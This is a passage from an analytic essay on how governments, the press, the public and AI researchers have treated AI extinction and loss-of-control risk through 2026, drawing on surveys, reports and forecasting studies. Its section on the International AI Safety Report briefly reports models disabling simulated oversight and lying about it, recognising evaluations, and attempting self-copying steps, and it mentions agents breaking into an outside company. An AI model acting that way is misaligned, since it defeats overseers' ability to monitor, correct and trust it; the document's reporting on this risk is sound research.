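The Bletchley governments also commissioned a regular scientific review. Its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), came out in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. This is wider than extinction risk because it includes disasters that people could reverse at great expense.

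The paper takes no side on how likely loss of control is. It reports that some experts consider it implausible, either because they expect AI never to have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think it likely enough to deserve attention, and some of them think even human extinction is plausible. The paper attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and where people will deploy them.

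They are more definite about existing systems, concluding that these lacked the abilities that a loss of control would require. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" did switch off simulated oversight and then make false statements about it. Leading models had also begun to recognise when they were being tested, so an evaluator could miss a dangerous ability. But the agents of early 2026 still failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. They could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing an identity check.

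The Hugging Face break-in in July gave reason to doubt that conclusion, and in November California sued OpenAI over it and other cases. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) puts the number of "loss-of-control incidents" in the suit at 80. The phrase covers much smaller events there than in the report, where it means that control is lost permanently or nearly so. Even so, agents that break into outside companies can do more than the report's description of early 2026 suggests.

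The report also bears on who must make the case for regulation. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Neither choice is therefore a safe default, and the report recommends no policy. Bengio, who chaired the report, was blunter in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026): "We can't be in total denial about those risks." The report supports him against people who refuse to examine the question, but less so against skeptics who have examined it and think the risk very low, because it lists that position as one that some experts hold.

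### The reversal of 2025

Official language changed sharply in early 2025. In January President Trump signed an order to remove barriers to AI development, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. In February governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration, for different reasons. Britain complained that the text did too little on national security and global governance. A few days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

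The renaming was less of a retreat than it looked. The government said that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and the institute kept testing for abilities relevant to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* reproduces results that the institute published in 2025 on the steps a model would need to take to copy itself. The models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at the other steps.

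The change was greater in Washington. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many people who had expected a big step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever humans can. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." His colleague Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which gives the opening of a December 2025 article for *MIT Technology Review*, quotes both men. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, after Congress had declined to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

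Sacks and Krishnan did give a reason, but it addressed only part of the believers' case. A disappointing product can justify a later forecast, and most of the people interviewed for the article said that their own timelines had lengthened slightly. But it can't show that a later, more capable system would be safe, and Russell told the interviewer that the case "isn't about imminence". The weakness of the argument made little political difference, and the government could ignore any burden of proof the 2023 statement had placed on skeptics. The two White House officials could reject in a few words a risk that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading companies had called a global priority, and Sacks was still advising the president a year later.

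### The return of concern in 2026

Governments returned to the subject in autumn 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and Amodei's call for a slowdown. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Both countries had agreed to the Bletchley text, so by this measure governments were further apart than in 2023.

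Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in an appeal the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He warned in his own name that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, whereas von der Leyen had left the gravest warning to the experts. Burnham wants to turn the appeal into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, but he has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

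Anthropic delayed training its next major model by six weeks, to January, and asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help build their successors. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) describes OpenAI and Burnham as following Anthropic's lead.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they would place the burden of proof differently. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put it on developers, who would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would presumably have to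 show that a particular model is dangerous. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Sacks opposed the legislation that Amodei had outlined in November. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes for its own benefit the rules meant to restrain it. In 2025 Sacks had said that the believers were wrong about the technology, and this time he attacked their motives. Anthropic might well gain from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, which would give Congress good reason to read the rules closely.

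The American government suffered little political damage for its statements in 2025, which suggests that the warnings of 2023 had not permanently changed what a government could say. Concern returned only after a serious incident and new pleas from the companies. Less visible work was steadier. Britain's institute kept testing through its change of name. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute, includes a section on assessing the risk of losing control and came out in July, before the alarm of the autumn. Officials who study AI treated the risk as an open question throughout, while their political leaders took it up or dropped it as circumstances changed.

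### Why official concern is not a second opinion

The European Commission, 28 countries, the United Nations and a British prime minister all took up the scientists' warnings of extinction, but their concern adds little independent evidence of the danger, because most of them learned about it from the scientists and executives who had issued the warnings. Von der Leyen quoted the 2023 statement. Bengio, who had signed it, went on to chair the scientific review that the Bletchley governments commissioned. Bengio, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council some seven weeks before Guterres made his appeal. Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* that he and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had gone to China to explain the danger to Shanghai's party secretary, who sits on the Politburo.

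When governments and newspapers repeat scientists' warnings without investigating the risk themselves, their support should add little to the evidence that the warnings are right. Suppose an engineer reports a crack in a bridge, and the mayor, the police and the local newspaper then warn drivers. The mayor's warning is evidence that the engineer was persuasive, and perhaps that the mayor's staff found no obvious mistake, but only the engineer has inspected the bridge. Likewise, Trump's officials had not investigated the risk themselves, so their change of policy in 2025 was little evidence that the scientists were wrong.

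Governments add evidence when they test models themselves. The British institute's results on self-copying did not depend on anyone's opinion about extinction, and they partly favoured the skeptics, because the models could not complete all the steps. Such tests measure what existing systems can do, so people can still disagree about later ones.

### The press

Public talk about AI had moved in six months from chatbots writing funny sea shanties to human extinction, according to a June 2023 *MIT Technology Review* newsletter excerpted by OODA Loop. The writer thought the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme, had shifted, and an extreme view had become "a mainstream talking point". Heaven pointed out in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* that politicians had also signed the May statement, including the California congressman Ted Lieu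 and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

Many people argued about the warnings. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, said that "ghost stories are contagious". The Columbia Journalism Review noted in its discussion of the statement that many experts saw such warnings as misplaced or at least premature. Wachter and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute had already written in *No need to wait for the future* (2023) that AI was not on a path to machines that surpass human intelligence, "assuming such a thing is even possible". They thought that imagined catastrophes drew attention away from bias, misinformation and the energy that AI consumes.

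The most prominent objection was a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build and control it, and that this competition brings technology companies investment and weakens the arguments for regulating them. They also argued that talk of doomsday lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation and leaves other communities out. Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies AI's social consequences, told the editors that letters by industry leaders draw boundaries around "who counts as an expert".

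Both reasons concern the effects of talking about extinction, so AI could still be dangerous even if the editors were right about every effect. They closed by contrasting "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of "actual risks", which assumes that extinction is not an actual risk. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price criticises the editorial. A week after the editorial, the *Washington Post* called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research, as Cegłowski had in 2016.

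The first reason has not held up well. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the investment and suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted investors and the rush to build more such systems then made people worry. The warnings also did not visibly weaken the case for regulation. They preceded the Bletchley summit, and their 2026 versions preceded the three proposals in Congress. Sacks now makes almost the opposite complaint to *Nature*'s, that alarm benefits the companies by producing regulation. The editors had a stronger case about competition between nations, since American dominance in AI became a stated aim of US policy. But the officials who pursued it most openly in 2025 rejected the warnings, so fear of extinction can hardly have been their motive.

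The second reason has more merit. The Bletchley agreement on testing was between governments and companies, and nobody there represented the people AI systems are already used on. The later scientific review had a much wider group of contributors, but its chair was one of the best-known signers of the 2023 statement.

In 2025 the press gave nearly opposite accounts of the worry's standing. In August, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), in *The Atlantic*, described the industry's apocalyptic voices as "more panicked" and "harder to dismiss". In December the *MIT Technology Review* article described them as "on the back foot" because of GPT-5, talk of an AI bubble and the mood in Washington. Its writer interviewed 20 people who work on AI safety and governance and found them still committed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that estimates of the time until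 AGI had still shortened from many decades to between a few years and 20 years. Hinton said the biggest change was that "people who are hard to dismiss" were now calling the technology dangerous.

In March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, said that people had started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties and had "just stopped talking about the end of the world". Six months later, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Fortune wrote that the Overton window was "more open than ever" to the subject.

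These are journalists' impressions of how much people were talking about the worry. It seems to have stayed respectable in the winter of 2025 even though people had lost interest in it. Hinton's remark points to a longer-lasting change. After 2023, a reporter who wanted to dismiss the worry as a crank's had to account for a Nobel laureate who shared it, and the article that described believers as on the defensive also included their responses at length. By then the press was treating both views as positions a serious person could hold, but it was far from treating skepticism as the unusual one.

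### The public

The public was more receptive to the warnings than the skeptical experts were in 2023. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that May found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, while 22% disagreed. Two years later, Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Neither result shows that most people accepted the extinction warnings. People can agree that AI "could" threaten civilisation without thinking it likely, and Pew's question covers concerns about lost jobs and fake videos as well as extinction.

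*Nature*'s editors, Wachter and Mittelstadt feared that hearing about extinction would make people care less about the harms AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would not differ in writing style.

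Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. A positive number means the headlines raised the rating. The adjusted *p*-value indicates how easily chance alone could produce a result at least that strong, after correcting for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

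| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
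| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen, but only one did. Participants in the second experiment rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every kind of outcome. The experiments are therefore evidence against a substantial distraction effect, but they can't rule out a small one.

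Whether or not they had seen the headlines, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. Few people can believe that human extinction is only about as serious as biased software, so perhaps many participants gave anything bad a high score, or did not really picture the end of humanity. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to how much the public would sacrifice to avoid extinction.

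The participants, drawn from an online panel balanced for gender and ideology, read a few headlines once. Years of coverage might affect people differently. The experiments also measured individual opinions, while much of the complaint about distraction concerns institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in a review of the evidence and lists agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention among the open questions. Ministers' time and research budgets are limited in a way that readers' capacity for worry may not be. Gilardi concluded, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

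The public's priorities have frustrated people who want to raise the alarm. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. They think people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. Drawing on earlier research and a test of messages on 1,063 respondents, they report that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for campaigning organisations, so they have an interest both in knowing what works and in recommending the approach they already use. Public anger about data centres, a more immediate grievance, may have helped Coxon's warning in the same way.

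## What surveys of AI researchers show about how common dismissal is

Most AI researchers who answer surveys put the chance of an AI catastrophe above zero, so outright dismissal is a minority position among them, as it probably was before 2023.

### Polls before 2023

In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) mentioned this result in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, where they reported their own 2012–2013 poll. They asked four groups to assume that machines would one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five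 long-run outcomes, the worst of which was an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 6% |
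| All | 170 | 31% | 18% |

The overall figure of 18% depends heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed. Two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that either man had helped to run or host. The most-cited authors are a better guide to the mainstream of the field, but there were only 29 of them, and their mean answer of 8% doesn't show how many dismissed the risk. The mean would also have been 8% if three had answered 77% and the other 26 had answered zero.

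### The 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, run in October 2023, five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Katja Grace leads research at AI Impacts, a Berkeley organisation that studies where AI is heading. Her team looked for the email address of everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and reached 18,459 working addresses. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 to participants. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) responded.

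Participants first had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, much as in the earlier poll. Later, each participant received a more direct question, chosen at random from three.

| What participants estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run impact, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
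| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that people's inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives the range in the last column unrounded, as 37.8% to 51.4%.

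The third row shows how much wording matters. A catastrophe that happens because people can't control AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than the event in the second row. Yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe. A difference between 5% and 10% in such a survey may therefore mean very little.

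News reports took the result to mean that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction, but researchers don't agree on any such number. For the question in the second row, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would produce the same two figures, because the median is the middle answer, while one very worried person pulls up the mean. The field looks mildly concerned if judged by the median and alarmed if judged by the mean, and neither figure shows how far apart the five answers are.

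The warnings of 2023 don't seem to have raised these estimates. The median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% when Grace's team first asked in 2016, and it was the same in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and both open letters appeared between the last two surveys, yet the share of researchers who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Over the same period, researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner, giving machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047 rather than 2060. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues used in 2023, but researchers from those two gave much the same answers in 2023 as the rest.

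The share of respondents who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Nearly all of that growth came before the 2023 extinction warnings.

*Popular Science*'s claim that AI researchers were not worried was therefore probably wrong even in 2015. Krueger's memories of ridicule in those years can still be accurate, because researchers may have kept such estimates to themselves. The 2023 statement may have changed what researchers were willing to say in public much more than what they believed.

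### How many answered zero

Many respondents could have dismissed the risk even though the median was 5%, since just under half could have answered zero without changing the median. Grace and her colleagues don't report how many answered zero, but other figures put limits on the number.

The lower limit comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which compares chatbots' answers with those of the 1,321 researchers in the table's second row. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, so the lowest 5%, at least 66 people, must have answered zero or a number that rounds to it. The upper limit comes from the question about long-run impact. Grace and colleagues found that 64% gave a non-zero chance to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. At most 36% can therefore have given the bad outcome no chance,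 and the true share is lower if anyone ruled out only the good one. If people treated the two questions alike, roughly 5% to 36% of them answered zero.

Near-zero answers are harder to count. On the same question, 42% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a less than 5% chance, but that group includes people who answered 4% as well as people who answered zero. Grace, defending the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, acknowledges that many of those who typed 0% or 1% may have meant a tiny fraction of a percent.

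An estimate of the chance of extinction doesn't show whether someone dismisses the subject, since a person can answer zero after careful thought or 5% with little patience for it. Of 671 participants asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Skeptics often hold this view, but many of the participants who shared it must also have given extinction a non-negligible probability.

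Researchers express more doubt when asked yes-or-no questions. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. These researchers may be more skeptical than others, but someone who puts the chance at 3% could also reasonably call such a catastrophe implausible.

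Few researchers dismissed the underlying argument. Grace's team summarised Russell's version, that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and 54% of participants called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But participants did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Many of them fell between believers who want serious effort now and people who reject the question.

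People who ask a chatbot how experts see the risk may not hear about this disagreement. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk warns that these models may convey a consensus that people don't share.

### The 85% who did not reply

Most of the researchers Grace's team invited did not respond, so the survey could overstate concern if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Even a modest difference in response rates would matter. Of those who responded, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only about half of those invited, and less than a third if they were three times as likely.

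The finding that few people answer zero is less sensitive to who replied if the true share in the survey is near its lower limit of 5% than if it is near its upper limit of 36%. If people who would answer zero were only a third as likely to reply as everyone else, 5% of respondents would correspond to about 14% of the field, while 36% would correspond to 63%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' objections that the survey plays up speculative dangers and has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on AI risk, paid for the survey. Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder.

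She has better evidence than that against a large bias. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Only about one in ten participants said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median chance given for extinction or permanent disempowerment was still 5%, so committed believers can't account for the overall median.

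That check can't detect people who ignored the email because they find all talk of AI's future silly. Grace asked people who declined the 2024 survey why they had done so, and only 12 replied. Two of them said they disapproved of the effects of such research, for instance that it draws attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones.

Her team also compared 369 people who had responded with 589 who had not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, though their answers were close to everyone else's. Answers varied slightly more with time in the field. Among researchers with at least 20 years in it, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all participants. Samuel Marks said that Anthropic's most senior employees were the most concerned, but the survey shows no such pattern across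 the field.

People are bad at estimating small probabilities, and even a perfect sample would not fix that. Karger and colleagues found that members of the public put the risk of extinction from AI nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that the same effect explains the researchers' answers, since someone who means one in a million would naturally type 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good argument against rounding as the explanation, but a weaker one against the possibility that many people have no settled estimate and would have given a different one if the answer format had been different.

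### What newer surveys add

By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In 2023, Grace's team asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace while 39% chose a faster one. The questions differ, and some of the change may come from differences in who took part, but the change is large enough to suggest that researchers have become more cautious since 2023.

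Wanting AI development to slow down is an imperfect measure of belief in extinction risk. Someone might want a slower pace only because they worry about job losses, and someone who fears extinction might still oppose a pause, as Amodei did in 2023. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that only a small group of campaigners is alarmed.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the most useful source on the reasons behind skepticism. ("P(doom)" is slang for one's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, some about AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research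 than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
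| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool also tended to think that the risks were overstated, that an off switch would work and that AGI should come soon. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to try to preserve itself and to want more caution.

At least 19% of respondents must have held both views, since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 42% thought AGI too distant to worry about. Perhaps they thought catastrophes could come from something short of AGI, or that specialists should worry so that others needn't. At most 23% did not agree that researchers should be concerned, including those who were neutral, so by that measure outright dismissal was a minority view in 2025 as well. But the 42% who saw no point in worrying about AGI yet shared Ng's 2015 position, which was still common two years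 after the warnings.

Grace repeated her survey in 2024, but her FAQ lists the results as still to come. The best count of researchers who put the risk at zero is therefore three years old and predates the Hugging Face break-in.

### Ignorance or selection

Field found that the least worried participants were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Of all participants, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and a third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem. Field infers that many experts are unconcerned partly because they don't know the arguments, and that explaining the basic concepts should come first.

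The same numbers also fit the opposite explanation, that people who already worry about AI read about it and some of them make it their job. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship in AI safety, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. There were at most about ten of them, but in a sample of 111, ten people who all know the vocabulary and all worry can account for part of the link between knowledge and worry, so a fairer test would leave them out.

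People can also understand an argument without knowing the term for it. Anyone who has followed Russell's coffee robot example understands instrumental convergence, even if they have never seen the phrase. Field also found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning concepts. A skeptic could use this to argue that ignorance of engineering causes alarm, with about as much justification as the claim that unfamiliarity with safety terms causes dismissal.

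The larger survey offers only weak evidence that researchers who think more about advanced AI worry more about it. Among those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little. One table in the paper suggests a far bigger gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That is hard to reconcile with another table, where the median for both groups is 5%. Grace and colleagues also caution that people may think about the topic because they are worried.

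A study that follows the same people over time can separate the two explanations better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) polled a Harvard audience before and after a talk by Soares, the president of MIRI, and a discussion in which Kestin raised counterarguments. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Hearing the argument can evidently move newcomers, as Field's explanation requires. But this audience had chosen to hear a talk on why AI might kill everyone, and its median estimate was around 50% before Soares began. The event also spent most of its hour on one side's case, so it shows that the case is persuasive but not that knowledge of the whole subject makes people worry.

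Ignorance probably explains some of the indifference, but it can't explain most of the disagreement, because researchers who had barely thought about the issue gave the same typical answer as the whole sample. It also doesn't explain LeCun's view, since he had debated the argument with Russell.

### Who counts as a contrarian

A contrarian departs from the view of most recognised experts, but most experts do not agree on any single estimate of this risk. The median estimate among 1,321 researchers was 5%. Whether a researcher who put the risk at 0.1% or 50% would be a contrarian depends on how far from the median an estimate must be to count as contrarian.

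| A contrarian is someone whose estimate is ... | At 0.1% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|
| outside the middle 90% of answers | No | No |
| more than 20 percentage points from the median | No | Yes |
| more than 20 times higher or lower than the median | Yes | No |
| more than five times higher or lower than the median | Yes | Yes |

The first rule counts neither 0.1% nor 50% as extreme, because all answers from 0% to 70% fall within the middle 90%. The second measures distance from the median in percentage points, so no answer below the median can be far enough away to count as extreme. The third and fourth use ratios, which make the drop from 5% to 0.1% larger than the rise from 5% to 50%. Each rule is defensible, so believers and skeptics can each choose one that makes the other side look extreme.

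The choice of experts matters as much as the rule. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. Compared with them, the researcher at 0.1% looks fairly ordinary and the one at 50% looks extreme. The researcher at 0.1% would stand out among the safety researchers in Field's survey, who strongly rejected the idea that the risks are overstated. Anyone asking what a contrarian has to justify first needs to settle which experts and which cut-off define a contrarian.

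## Forecasting studies and debates between the two sides

Surveys record people's beliefs but don't expose them to objections. In a few studies and public events since 2022, believers and skeptics have had to respond to each other, and their exchanges show more clearly what each side thinks the other has to prove.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various threats to humanity, then explained and debated their reasoning, with incentives to share their most persuasive arguments. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially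 changed the other's views.

The two groups often disagreed less about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the specialists did. This is a reason to give less weight to their forecasts of AI progress, but it is little evidence about whether more capable AI will kill people.

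Karger and colleagues find the stalemate puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if they were seeking confirmation of their existing views, since no forecaster will face embarrassment in 2100 for being wrong. In support, they report that the participants most convinced of the risk gave extreme estimates for distant events but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. This evidence counts against those participants, but a superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is just as unlikely to be corrected.

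Some readers had a simpler explanation, that the skeptics had never properly heard the case. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had not encountered the arguments before and had too little time to consider them alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. If Alexander and McCluskey were right, believers had hardly presented their case, so the tournament could not show whether they had failed to prove it.

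### Eight weeks in spring 2023

The institute ran a second study in April and May 2023, partly to test these objections. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the full account, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

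There were 11 skeptics and 11 believers, whom the researchers call "concerned". The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The organisers wanted believers who were likely to put it above 10%. They began with recommendations from the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Because the organisers picked people for disagreeing, only changes in the groups' views are informative, and the size of the gap between them doesn't measure how common either view is.

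The skeptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff suggested. Most of them also questioned experts, from DeepMind and elsewhere, in three sessions. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the opposing view and look for the cruxes of their disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median believer spent 31.

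The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which machines permanently rule over billions of people would not count, so the question was narrower than the one Grace's team asked AI researchers, which included permanent disempowerment.

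| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
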